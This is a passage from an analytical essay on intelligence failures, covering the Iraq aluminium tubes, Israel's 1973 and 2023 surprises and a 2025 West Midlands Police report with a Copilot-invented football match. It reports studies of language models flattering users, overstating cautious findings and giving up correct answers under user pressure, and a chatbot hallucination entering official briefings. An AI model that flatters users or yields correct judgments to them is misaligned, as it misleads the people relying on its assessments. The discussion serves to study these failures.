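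His objection is weaker for the nuclear program than for the other weapons. Whether the tubes suited Iraq's rockets was a technical question, and the answer was available in 2001. If the CIA had accepted that answer, it would by its own account have lost its reason for saying that Iraq was rebuilding the program. The Energy Department's remaining evidence was weak. The Senate committee found that the magnets were probably for missiles and that reports did not show any recent transfer of scientists into nuclear work. A careful analyst could have agreed with the State bureau. For biological weapons, by contrast, exposing Curveball would have removed the best evidence but left the old suspicions.

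The agencies also had a chance to correct the mistake before the war. In early 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found 13,000 finished rockets at Nasser, made from the older tubes. Many of the remaining tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted new ones with a protective coating. Documents showed that Iraqi engineers had demanded unusually precise tubes to improve the rockets. The CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. Its analysts were now treating evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, which was a different problem from a missing caveat.

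### How models summarize cautious findings

Language models can make a summary more certain than its source even when no one asks them to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They checked the 4,900 resulting summaries for three changes: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients became a result about patients in general; turning a past-tense finding into a general claim in the present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation. An intelligence summary would make the same kind of change if it turned "Iraqi agents sought tubes that could serve in centrifuges" into "Iraq is buying centrifuge tubes".

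The models differed widely. Depending on the prompt, LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained a broad conclusion more often than the originals by 69 to 73 percentage points, ChatGPT-4o's by 45 to 60 and DeepSeek's by 26 to 67. The Claude models ranged from one point below the originals to 20 above. The researchers also compared the models with experts who had summarized the same medical articles for a journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

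Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries when the researchers simply asked for a summary, and 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did help. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. However, ordinary chat services don't usually let users change this setting.

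These figures don't measure how often a summary was wrong, since a broad statement can be justified and a change of tense is often harmless. The newest models tested were also from early 2025, and current models follow instructions far better. But newer models in the test tended to do worse than older ones, so an agency should test the model it uses rather than assume that the problem has been fixed.

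### How models read "possible"

A caveat's wording can also survive while its meaning changes. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, found that language models of the time struggled to connect words such as "likely" with numbers. The models also struggled to combine such words, which layering requires. For example, they had trouble seeing that if one event is likely and another impossible, the two are not likely to happen together. Extra training improved the results considerably.

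Recent models are much better at the first task. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to 11 expressions of probability. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, they gave somewhat higher numbers than people.

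The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. Some people take the word to mean almost zero and others about half. The gap matters if a model converts an old report to the official US scale, where 37 percent is "unlikely" and 51 percent is "roughly even chance". The model could then make a claim sound more likely while appearing only to standardize the language.

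The researchers also tested whether each model was self-consistent. They gave it a numerical probability, asked for a word that matched, and then asked in a separate request what number the word meant. The leading models usually gave a number close to the original, but a few models did no better than chance. If an agency used one of those few to draft an assessment and another to summarize it, a probability could change twice without anyone editing the judgment.

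Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same expression of uncertainty a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they already treated as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. In 2002 nearly everything published about Iraq suggested that it had banned weapons. A model trained on that material might have assigned the State bureau's "may" a higher probability than the bureau intended.

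### A caveat's chances over four rewrites

Small losses add up when each draft is based on the one before. Suppose each rewrite has an 80 percent chance of keeping a caveat, and a text is rewritten four times, from an agency paper to an estimate, its key judgments, a one-page article and a set of talking points. The chance that the caveat reaches the reader is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. If the judgment has three such caveats, and each is kept or dropped independently of the others, the chance that all three reach the reader is only 7 percent.

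| What the agency does | Chance that the caveat reaches the reader |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Checks each draft against the previous one and restores half of the lost caveats | 66% |
| Checks each draft against the previous one and restores four in five | 85% |
| Checks only the last draft, against the original paper, and restores four in five | 88% |
| Writes every version directly from the original paper | 80% |

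One check against the original works slightly better than four checks that each use the previous draft, because a caveat restored early can disappear again later. It also takes less work, but the checker needs the original.

The choice of instruction also matters. As a rough illustration, if the effects that Peters and Chin-Yee measured applied equally to lost caveats, setting the temperature to zero would raise the figure of 41 percent to about 79, and a general request to avoid inaccuracies would lower it to about 21. A more specific request is likely to work better, because someone can check whether the model followed it. The agency could have the model list, for each judgment in the original, how probable it is, how good the evidence is and which agencies disagree, and then mark where each item appears in the new draft. Ordinary software could flag any item without a match.

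Such a check on the white paper would have flagged within seconds that "we assess" and the dissents from the State bureau and the Air Force were missing. It would not have flagged "most agencies", because that phrase was already in the estimate. The official who wanted to avoid the first person could still have kept "we assess" out. A model given only his instruction might well have deleted the phrase, as his staff did. If he had also told it to keep every expression of doubt, it could have written "US analysts assess" instead.

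## Israel in 1973 and 2023: warnings held back by a settled view

Israeli military intelligence twice explained away much more evidence than the CIA did with the rockets that inspectors found in Iraq. In 1973 it dismissed the Egyptian army's preparations for war as an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. In 2023 its officers had Hamas's plan for invading Israel but thought Hamas could not carry it out. Hamas attacked on October 7, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

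### The Concept

The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the Yom Kippur surprise, blamed it first on an assumption that became known as the Concept. The Concept held that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyze the main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

The Concept rested on good sources, and for several years events seemed to confirm it. But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed his aim. He now planned to seize a limited area of Sinai under the cover of his air defenses and so force negotiations over the rest. He did not need new bombers for that, but Military Intelligence kept waiting for them.

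The evidence against the Concept was strong by early October. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Prime Minister Golda Meir weeks earlier. The forces on both fronts were larger than ever, and on the night of October 4 the Soviet Union began flying out its advisers' families. On October 5, Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, told the General Staff that the chance of war was "lower than low". At 4:45 that afternoon his agency received a message warning of war, according to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*.

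Zeira had a reason for his view, since Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes him as saying that an officer who sees this for the fourth time takes it as "data of a drill". But three false alarms do not justify rating the chance of war "lower than low". Laplace's rule of succession, a rough formula for such cases, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record, which puts the chance of war at the fourth build-up at 1 in 5. That would have been enough to justify the partial call-up of reserves that the commission thought the army's chief of staff should have recommended at the start of the week.

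By October 5, five of Zeira's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria disagreed with him and thought war was certain or highly likely. Government officials did not know this, because Military Intelligence was the only body that assessed intelligence for them, and it sent them a single estimate. Zeira changed his mind at about 4:30 a.m. on October 6, after a warning from Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel's foreign intelligence service. Even then, he expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m.

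### The lieutenant's papers

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov tracked Egyptian units for the army's Southern Command. On October 1 and 3, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers showing that Egypt was preparing for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia believed in the Concept, and the papers did not reach the head of Military Intelligence.

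Intelligence officers in the navy and in the Northern Command also concluded that the enemy was preparing an attack. They had access to fewer secret sources than headquarters did, which may have helped them. They based their judgment on what the ships and tanks were doing, while headquarters interpreted the same activity according to what it thought Sadat wanted.

### The devices that were "totally quiet"

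Israel had hidden listening devices on Egyptian telephone and cable lines. In May 1973 the devices helped show that an Egyptian build-up was only a drill, and Israel's leaders came to believe they would have at least 48 hours' warning of a war from them. Only Zeira could order the devices switched on. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* describes how senior intelligence officers asked him to turn them on in the week before the war. He refused, partly because he feared Egypt would find them and partly because he was sure there would be no war.

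On October 5, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan asked Zeira whether anything was unusual on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." The chief of staff, David Elazar, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, told the commission that he had been completely certain they were on.

Accounts of how the devices were used still differ. Zeira said in 2013 that they had run for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday, October 5, and had picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis agrees, but the commander of the unit that operated the devices calls that run a technical check. The devices might not have helped much anyway, since Kipnis says the Egyptians delivered the order to attack by hand, in paper envelopes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal* summarizes the opposing view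 of the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, who considers trust in the devices the main reason leaders discounted their other warnings.

The misunderstanding could make war seem much less likely than the evidence justified. If working devices would pick up signs of a coming war four times in five, and would stay quiet nine times in ten when no war was coming, a week of silence would cut the 1 in 5 chance of war to about 1 in 20. But devices that are off are silent either way, so the chance stays at 1 in 5. Zeira told the commission that these sources were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong, but he left them off because he thought their assessment was correct.

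An AI system that reports "no unusual activity" should therefore also list which sources were working.

### Hamas's plan

Israel learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018. Shin Bet, its domestic security agency, did not consider the plan a realistic threat, according to its own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). In May 2022 Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version, which it called Jericho Wall. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* reports that most senior officers who discussed it saw it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build, not a plan it might soon use.

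One reason was that the plan was far larger than anything they were preparing for. The Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers at two points by one account, and several dozen at six to eight points by another. About 5,000 people crossed on October 7. Officers also trusted the expensive barrier Israel had built above and below ground, and they believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long truce. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* summarizes the army's inquiries of February 2025, which found that analysts had focused on Hamas's intentions and paid too little attention to its capabilities.

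The plan also came to seem less serious as officers passed it on. A Southern Command document of November 2022 devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground assault, which it called a "raid". Some officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had first found it in 2018, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on it for five years. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall after the war began. The head of the army's Operations Division was never briefed on it, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*.

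### The people who warned

Only two or three junior members of Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. The best known is V., a noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. She had followed Hamas's exercises and saw that they matched the plan. Shortly before the attack, she emailed senior intelligence officers that "it is no longer a plan only on paper," according to IDA, an American defense research institute.

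One recipient, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, had told her that this was a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, which calls her W. When she contacted the division again at the end of September, he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday, which ended the day before Hamas attacked.

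The soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, had reported Hamas training and strange activity near the fence for months. Survivors and bereaved families told journalists that officers dismissed these reports. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) describes a report by the October Council, a group of survivors and bereaved families, in which soldiers say that people still fear raising warnings.

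### What the inquiries have found

One of the army's February 2025 inquiries concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, "not even at the lowest intelligence level". That can be true only if it means nobody predicted the date, because V. had warned that the plan was real, and the same set of inquiries counted at least ten warning signs in two years.

A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and corrected this in November 2025. It found that the attack "did not emerge from an information vacuum", as i24NEWS reported, and that proper analysis of the information that came in on the last night could have produced a clear warning. Another retired general, Roni Numa, has separately investigated how the army handled Jericho Wall, but his mandate doesn't cover politicians. An independent state commission could also examine politicians.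 A bill to create one passed its preliminary reading by 65 votes to 50 on November 25, 2026, with three readings to go, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

### Did technology weaken the warning?

There is good evidence that Israel relied too much on technology to defend the border. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the army's findings, and confidence in the barrier led commanders to station fewer troops along the border.

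The evidence about AI is much thinner. It comes mainly from a July 2026 speech by Numa, reported in Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Numa said he was shocked to find "very serious people" in the units who believed that speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and Arab culture. He has seen the army's records, so his remark deserves some weight. But he was describing what people believed, and he did not say how many listeners the army had replaced or identify any intercept that the software had garbled. In *50 years and one day* (2026), Milshtein also blames trust in technology over cultural understanding, but his article is a commentary.

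V.'s case suggests that such tools were not the main problem. Israel had collected the plan and observed the exercises, and V., who understood both, had connected them. Better transcription would have given Amidror more evidence, but he would probably have dismissed that too. If the army did cut its Arabic specialists, though, it had fewer people who could write a warning like hers.

### The two failures compared

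| | 1973 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled view | Egypt will not attack without more air power | Hamas is deterred and could manage only a small raid |
| Evidence against it | Armies massed on two fronts; Soviet families leaving | A written plan, and exercises that followed it |
| Who disagreed | Most senior analysts of Egypt and Syria; several field officers | Two or three junior analysts; border observers |
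| Final warning | From a spy, hours before the attack | Signs overnight that nobody treated as a warning |

The army judged the surprise of 2023 to be worse, because in 1973 Israel's leaders had at least debated calling up the reserves. The two failures also call for different remedies, because a secret vote among the senior analysts would have exposed their disagreement at once in 1973 but would probably have confirmed the mistake in 2023.

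### Dissent on orders

After 1973, Military Intelligence set up a Review Department, known as the Devil's Advocate, to argue against its assessments. Since the mid-1980s, the department's head has reported directly to the director of Military Intelligence. The department still existed in 2023, but the army's inquiries found that there had been "no systematic effort to challenge" the prevailing view of Hamas.

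In the weeks before the attack, the army set up "red teams" to question the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. At the end of September, the teams largely agreed with that belief and reported that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. Ynetnews does not say whether the Review Department supplied these teams, so their conclusion is not a fair measure of the department.

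Experiments give some reason to expect weak results from assigned dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had small groups discuss a problem with one member who disagreed, either with apparent sincerity or openly as a devil's advocate. Groups produced more and better solutions when the dissent seemed sincere. Laboratory discussions differ greatly from the work of an intelligence agency, but the finding fits 2023, when the sincere dissenter was right and the appointed ones were wrong.

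When an analyst tells a language model to argue the opposite case, the model is always an appointed dissenter. It will write a fluent objection whether the assessment is right or wrong, so the existence of an objection is no evidence either way. The objection is useful only if it cites particular reports that the analyst can check.

### How often models give way to the user

Without such an instruction, a model's assessment may shift towards the view of the person asking. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that users' opinions swayed models less than credible outside sources did. But in October 1973 the most credible source was Military Intelligence, so a model that gave official assessments more weight than a lieutenant's would have agreed with Zeira.

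Measured rates of sycophancy vary widely. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects earlier results. In one study, *SycEval* (2025), models abandoned their first answer for the user's in 58.2 percent of cases. Most of these changes were corrections, with about 44 percent of cases going from a wrong answer to a right one and about 15 percent from right to wrong. In another study, models agreed with users' false claims 63.7 percent of the time on average. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which models dropped between 10 and 80 percent of their correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", depending on the model and the wording.

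The same paper explains why a falling rate can mislead. Suppose a user's opinion lowers a model's confidence in its answer by 20 percentage points. A model that starts at 95 percent falls to 75 and keeps its answer, while one that starts at 60 falls to 40 and may switch, even though the user influenced both equally. A newer model that knows more will therefore change fewer answers on a standard test, even if it is just as easy to sway when the evidence is thin, as it usually is in intelligence.

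Tests that include more recent models still find the problem. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judge a user's conduct independently and then answer the user. Models that had judged the user to be wrong often did not tell them so. The opposite change was significantly rarer in all seven. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), when the user pressed a wrong opinion over several rounds, three models gave up more correct answers that they could demonstrably produce.

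These tests do not establish that newer models are less sycophantic. They differ too much to combine into a trend, and the commercial models named here date from 2025 or earlier. An agency would have to test its own model, preferably on questions without a clear answer.

### A filter that learns what readers like

No official can read everything, so an agency might train a system to pick out the most useful reports. The easiest way to train it is on the reports that readers opened, cited or rated as useful. If readers usually reject reports that contradict their view, the system will learn to rank such reports low. Readers then stop seeing those reports and cannot rate them, so their ratings cannot correct the ranking. Even if every report the system shows is true, readers see a biased sample of the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy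 as this kind of problem.

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But removing the ratings might not be enough to solve the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2022 finding that large models already agreed with users' opinions before any training on human approval.

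The alternative is to rank reports by what it would cost to ignore them. The figures in this example are invented:

| Report | Chance the reader rates it useful | Chance it is right | Cost of ignoring it if it is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas wants the truce to continue | 70% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hamas has tested a new rocket | 60% | 80% | 5 | 4 |
| Hamas is rehearsing its invasion plan | 10% | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

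Ranking reports by expected harm instead of approval moves the invasion report from last place to first. Ranking by expected harm is close to what the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wanted from estimates after the Soviet war scare. But any sufficiently terrible claim will reach the top, however doubtful, and an official who reads ten such warnings a day will soon ignore them all.

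The agency could limit that by reserving, say, two of every 20 places for the reports that most strongly contradict the current assessment. Analysts would first write down the assessment and list what would count against it. In 1973, the list would have included any sign that Egypt planned a war it could fight without new bombers. A model would then compare each report with the list. It would not have access to the reader's views, because models give franker judgments when they are not answering the person concerned.

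The system should also keep a running list of the reports that analysts have explained away. A single build-up may well be an exercise, but by October 5, 1973, analysts had used that explanation for both the size of the Egyptian force and its position at the front, and they still had no good explanation for the departure of Soviet families. A running list would have shown Dayan how heavily analysts were relying on the exercise to explain the evidence. The agency could test the system by feeding it old reports, such as Siman-Tov's papers, and checking whether they reach senior officials.

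Ranking alone would not have helped V., because Amidror knew of her warning and rejected it. Someone outside his chain of command also needed to read her report. A system could have sent it to Halevi with the 2018 version of the plan. He might have rejected the warning too, but he would have known the plan existed.

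## West Midlands Police, 2025: an invented football match in an intelligence report

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham in England, exaggerated a threat, unlike the Israeli officers who dismissed a real one in 2023. Some of the force's false information came from an AI system. The case is unusually well documented because Parliament and the police inspectorate obtained the force's plans, emails and recordings of its briefings.

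The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6. The city council sets safety conditions for such matches with help from a safety advisory group, which includes police officers and councillors. On October 16, on the police's recommendation, the group advised Villa to admit no Maccabi fans. It met again on October 24 to consider a written police report. The report cited a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United, but the two had never played each other.

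The police feared a repeat of the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, found that the Dutch accounts agree on the outline: some Maccabi fans caused disorder first, and some local people then responded with violent, antisemitic attacks.

### From the first search to the written report

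Three levels of commander ran the police operation. The gold commander set the strategy, the silver commander wrote the tactical plan, and bronze commanders handled particular tasks such as intelligence. In a letter to Parliament, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, traces the invented match to September 5, when an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi last played in Britain (Guildford, 2026). *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter of January 14 from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, covers most of what followed.

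| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 5 | The intelligence manager emails the Copilot result to the silver commander, who puts it in his plan. |
| September 17 | The manager briefs the first gold meeting on it. The force still plans to admit Maccabi fans. |
| October 1 | Dutch police commanders describe the Amsterdam violence to the force in a video call. |
| October 7 | The police brief the advisory group orally and say they would prefer no away fans. |
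| October 10 | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam. |
| October 16 | After a second oral briefing, the group advises Villa to admit no Maccabi fans. |
| October 24 | The group meets again, with a written report that contains the invented match. |

The oral briefings were more accurate than the documents. Cooke reviewed the recordings and found one discrepancy in the October 7 briefing, about how many Palestinian flags fans had burned. The October 16 briefing did not repeat the errors in the gold commander's letter.

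Both documents were responses to requests for justification. On October 9 the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans, and the inaccurate letter followed a day later. After the advice of October 16 drew public criticism, he asked for a written report on the intelligence behind it, with information "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". He was asking people to support a conclusion they had already reached, as NSA did when it asked the *Maddox* for proof of an attack.

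### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the October 24 report:

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain on November 9, 2023, against West Ham. | There was no such match. One interviewee said the claim came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days. | He found no evidence for this. The Dutch police said 1,200. |
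| More than 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli armed forces. | The force had conflated several sources and stated the result as fact. |
| The day before the match, 500 to 600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities. | Fans had targeted individuals, not the areas where Muslims lived. |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags. | The Dutch police knew of one flag. Official reports recorded three incidents involving flags. |
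| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | One official report mentioned an assault on one driver. |
| They threw members of the public into the river. | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries. | One officer had suffered hearing loss. |

Cooke traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. He attributed the claim about the armed forces to conflation and judged that the claims about flags, taxi drivers and injured officers exaggerated the evidence. The river claim was worse because it presented the victim's side as the attackers.

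The figure of 500 to 600 fans may have a similar origin. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, had studied the Dutch reports. According to UK Parliament's transcript, he told a hearing on December 1 that 50 to 70 fans had been involved in the trouble over the flag and the taxis. He said another 400 were in a casino while a crowd waited outside to ambush them. He thought the police had added the two groups together, which gives 450 to 470, a little below the figure in the report. If he is right, most of the supposed attackers were people the Dutch police had to protect.

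### 5,000, 2,000 or 1,200 officers

The force's own records of the video call put the number of Dutch officers at about 2,000, not the 5,000 in its report. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the true figure was 1,200. They also recalled telling the force about an Israeli national team match in Paris, for which they understood France had deployed 5,000 officers. Somebody may have attached the Paris figure to Amsterdam, much as NSA apparently combined two North Vietnamese messages in 1964.

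Guildford explained the figure differently at a hearing on January 6 (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He called 5,000 a "professional assumption" about the total over three or four days and admitted that the force had not checked it with the Dutch police. Four days at 1,200 officers a day would give 4,800, but that counts an officer who worked every day four times. Four days at the force's own figure of 2,000 would give 8,000. The report presented the number as a fact. If it was an estimate, the report should have said so.

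The figure of 2,000 is also hard to check. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police took notes by hand, typed them into an email on October 9, eight days after the call, and threw the originals away. Nobody had recorded the call.

### More claims from Copilot

The Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot had contributed more than the West Ham match. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. They described the October 24 report's false claims about the fans' behavior as "partly AI-generated".

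The gold commander's letter of October 10 already contained some of this material. It put the number of Dutch police at 2,000, claimed that people had been thrown into the river, and described the disorder as organized and aimed at Muslims. The MPs did not specify which of these statements came from the AI search, so it is unclear whether AI produced only one of the eight errors and people the other seven. But even if Copilot supplied the river claim, the police had official Dutch reports that contradicted it.

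The MPs also did not publish the wording of the Amsterdam query. It would be useful to know, because sycophancy makes a model more likely to blame the fans if the question assumes they were to blame.

### How the material escaped checking

Cooke found that some of the information in the October 24 report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence unit. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told MPs that intelligence staff normally assess incoming information, look for corroboration and give it a handling code. The bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Instead, the silver commander drew together material that the force had collected throughout its planning, some of which it had not properly validated.

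An intelligence manager had supplied the invented match, so bypassing the unit does not explain it. By October 24 the claim had appeared in an email, a tactical plan and a briefing to senior officers. Each made it look more established, although nobody had added evidence.

The police could easily have checked whether the match took place. Mann pointed out that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. If the police believed Maccabi fans had visited London two years earlier, they should have asked London's Metropolitan Police how the fans behaved. They would have learned that the match never happened, and could have asked instead about Maccabi's last match in England, against Chelsea, which 3,000 Maccabi fans attended.

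The force also overlooked what the lack of police records suggested about Maccabi's fans. The national football policing system held nothing on the club's matches in Britain. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, told MPs that the club had played there but that no incidents were on record. Police file reports on matches with notable trouble, so the lack of reports was modest evidence that the fans had behaved well. Staff treated it as a gap in their information and turned to Google and Copilot.

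### Why the inspector found confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe information that supports a view one already holds. Cooke concluded that this bias influenced what the police told the advisory group and how strongly they said it. They overstated the Maccabi fans' share of the blame for the violence in Amsterdam. They also sent an unusual number of senior officers to the group's meetings, and their emphasis left its members "little or no option" but to agree.

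The force had also limited its chances of hearing a different view. It consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recent European matches in other countries. It consulted Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban.

The direction of the errors supports Cooke. All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. If each error had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going this way would have been 1 in 128. The errors were not independent, and Cooke listed only some of those he found, so the true odds were less extreme. Still, ordinary carelessness would probably have produced a few mistakes in the fans' favor.

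The police did have reasons to worry. In early September they received high-confidence intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" for the match. Roberts argued that parts of the Amsterdam account were undisputed, including a torn-down flag, a disturbance around a taxi and "some pretty appalling chanting". But the Home Affairs Committee found that the police told the advisory group far more about the danger from Maccabi fans than about the danger to them. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the recommendation, though the committee could not rule out political pressure.

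Confirmation bias better explains why the false claims about Amsterdam survived than why the West Ham match did. The match entered the plan while the force still expected to admit the fans, and the sentence about it mentioned no trouble. Officers had no particular reason to want it to be true and just didn't check it. But the Amsterdam claims supported the recommendation that the officers were defending.

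### "We do not use AI"

Guildford told MPs on December 1 that the reference to the West Ham match was "completely wrong" and came from "social media scraping". When the MP Paul Kohler suggested the force had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." A few days later, The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* reported the suspicion.

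At the January 6 hearing he went further and said, "We do not use AI." He now said that an officer had found nothing in the football system and had "basically googled" the last match. When the committee's chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, he repeated that he had been told it was just a Google search. O'Hara also told the MPs that nobody had used AI.

Three days later, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate, Guildford learned that it had used Copilot. Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) prints the letter in which he corrected his evidence and said his earlier belief was "honestly held". His letter of January 15 helps explain the mistake. The force's football officer had searched Google and the intelligence manager had separately used Copilot, so the explanation Guildford received was incomplete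 but not invented.

The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not misled MPs intentionally. The evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that nobody had initially told him or O'Hara about it. But other people in the force knew by January 6, and the committee criticized Guildford's "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier.

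If the silver commander's plan had recorded "Copilot search, September 5, not checked" beside the match, Guildford's staff could have answered the question by opening the plan. The note would also have warned whoever wrote the report. Source descriptions record the same kind of information about informants, and the force needed one for Copilot.

### The consequences

On January 14 Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told the House of Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford, as Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records. Guildford retired that month. His temporary successor, Scott Green, turned off Copilot until the force had guidelines for using AI, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. Green also accepted the finding of confirmation bias and said the force should have consulted other places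 where Maccabi had played.

Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported on March 5 that Copilot was still switched off. It is unclear whether the force has since adopted new rules. Switching off one tool is a sensible emergency measure, but staff who want a quick answer can still use a public chatbot. Requiring staff to disclose every AI search would be more useful in the long run, provided they can do so without fear of punishment.

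The police conduct watchdog opened an investigation on January 19 (IOPC (2026)). By August 26 it was investigating five people, including Guildford, for possible misconduct. According to the IOPC, one staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the October 24 report. The watchdog had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. Cooke called his findings preliminary and promised a fuller report, which does not seem to have appeared.

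### How much the AI error changed the decision

The invented match almost certainly did not cause the ban. Senior officers heard about it on September 17 and kept planning for away fans. Roberts's review for the national football policing unit identified the October 1 call with the Dutch police as the "tipping point", and Guildford agreed. By October 7 the force preferred a ban. The advisory group gave its advice on October 16, before it received the report that mentioned the match.

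Copilot's claims about Amsterdam could have mattered more, since some of them were in the letter of October 10. Cooke thought the gold and silver commanders must have had the letter's inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation. But they had stated their preference before the letter, so the AI material probably strengthened the case for a ban more than it created it. That judgment could change if someone ran the Amsterdam query before October 7, because its results might then have helped form the preference or influenced how officers understood the Dutch police.

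The written report could also have affected the second decision. The advisory group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" at the October 24 meeting, and the ban stayed in place. The watchdog's statement that this report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" can apply only to that meeting, not to the advice eight days earlier. An accurate report might have given the group a reason to reconsider, though the group would still have had to deal with the threats from local people.

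An automatic check against a list of past matches would have caught the West Ham error in seconds. It would have missed the other seven errors, so the report would have looked more reliable but been almost as misleading. To correct those, someone had to compare each sentence with the Dutch reports the force already had, or send the draft to the Dutch police and ask whether they recognized its account of events.

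## The Chinese ship, 2026: a chatbot's error in official format

In the spring of 2026, a few months after the dispute over the Birmingham match, a chatbot error led an intelligence report to falsely describe a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The US was at war with Iran, and its military was preparing to board the ship when officials found the mistake.

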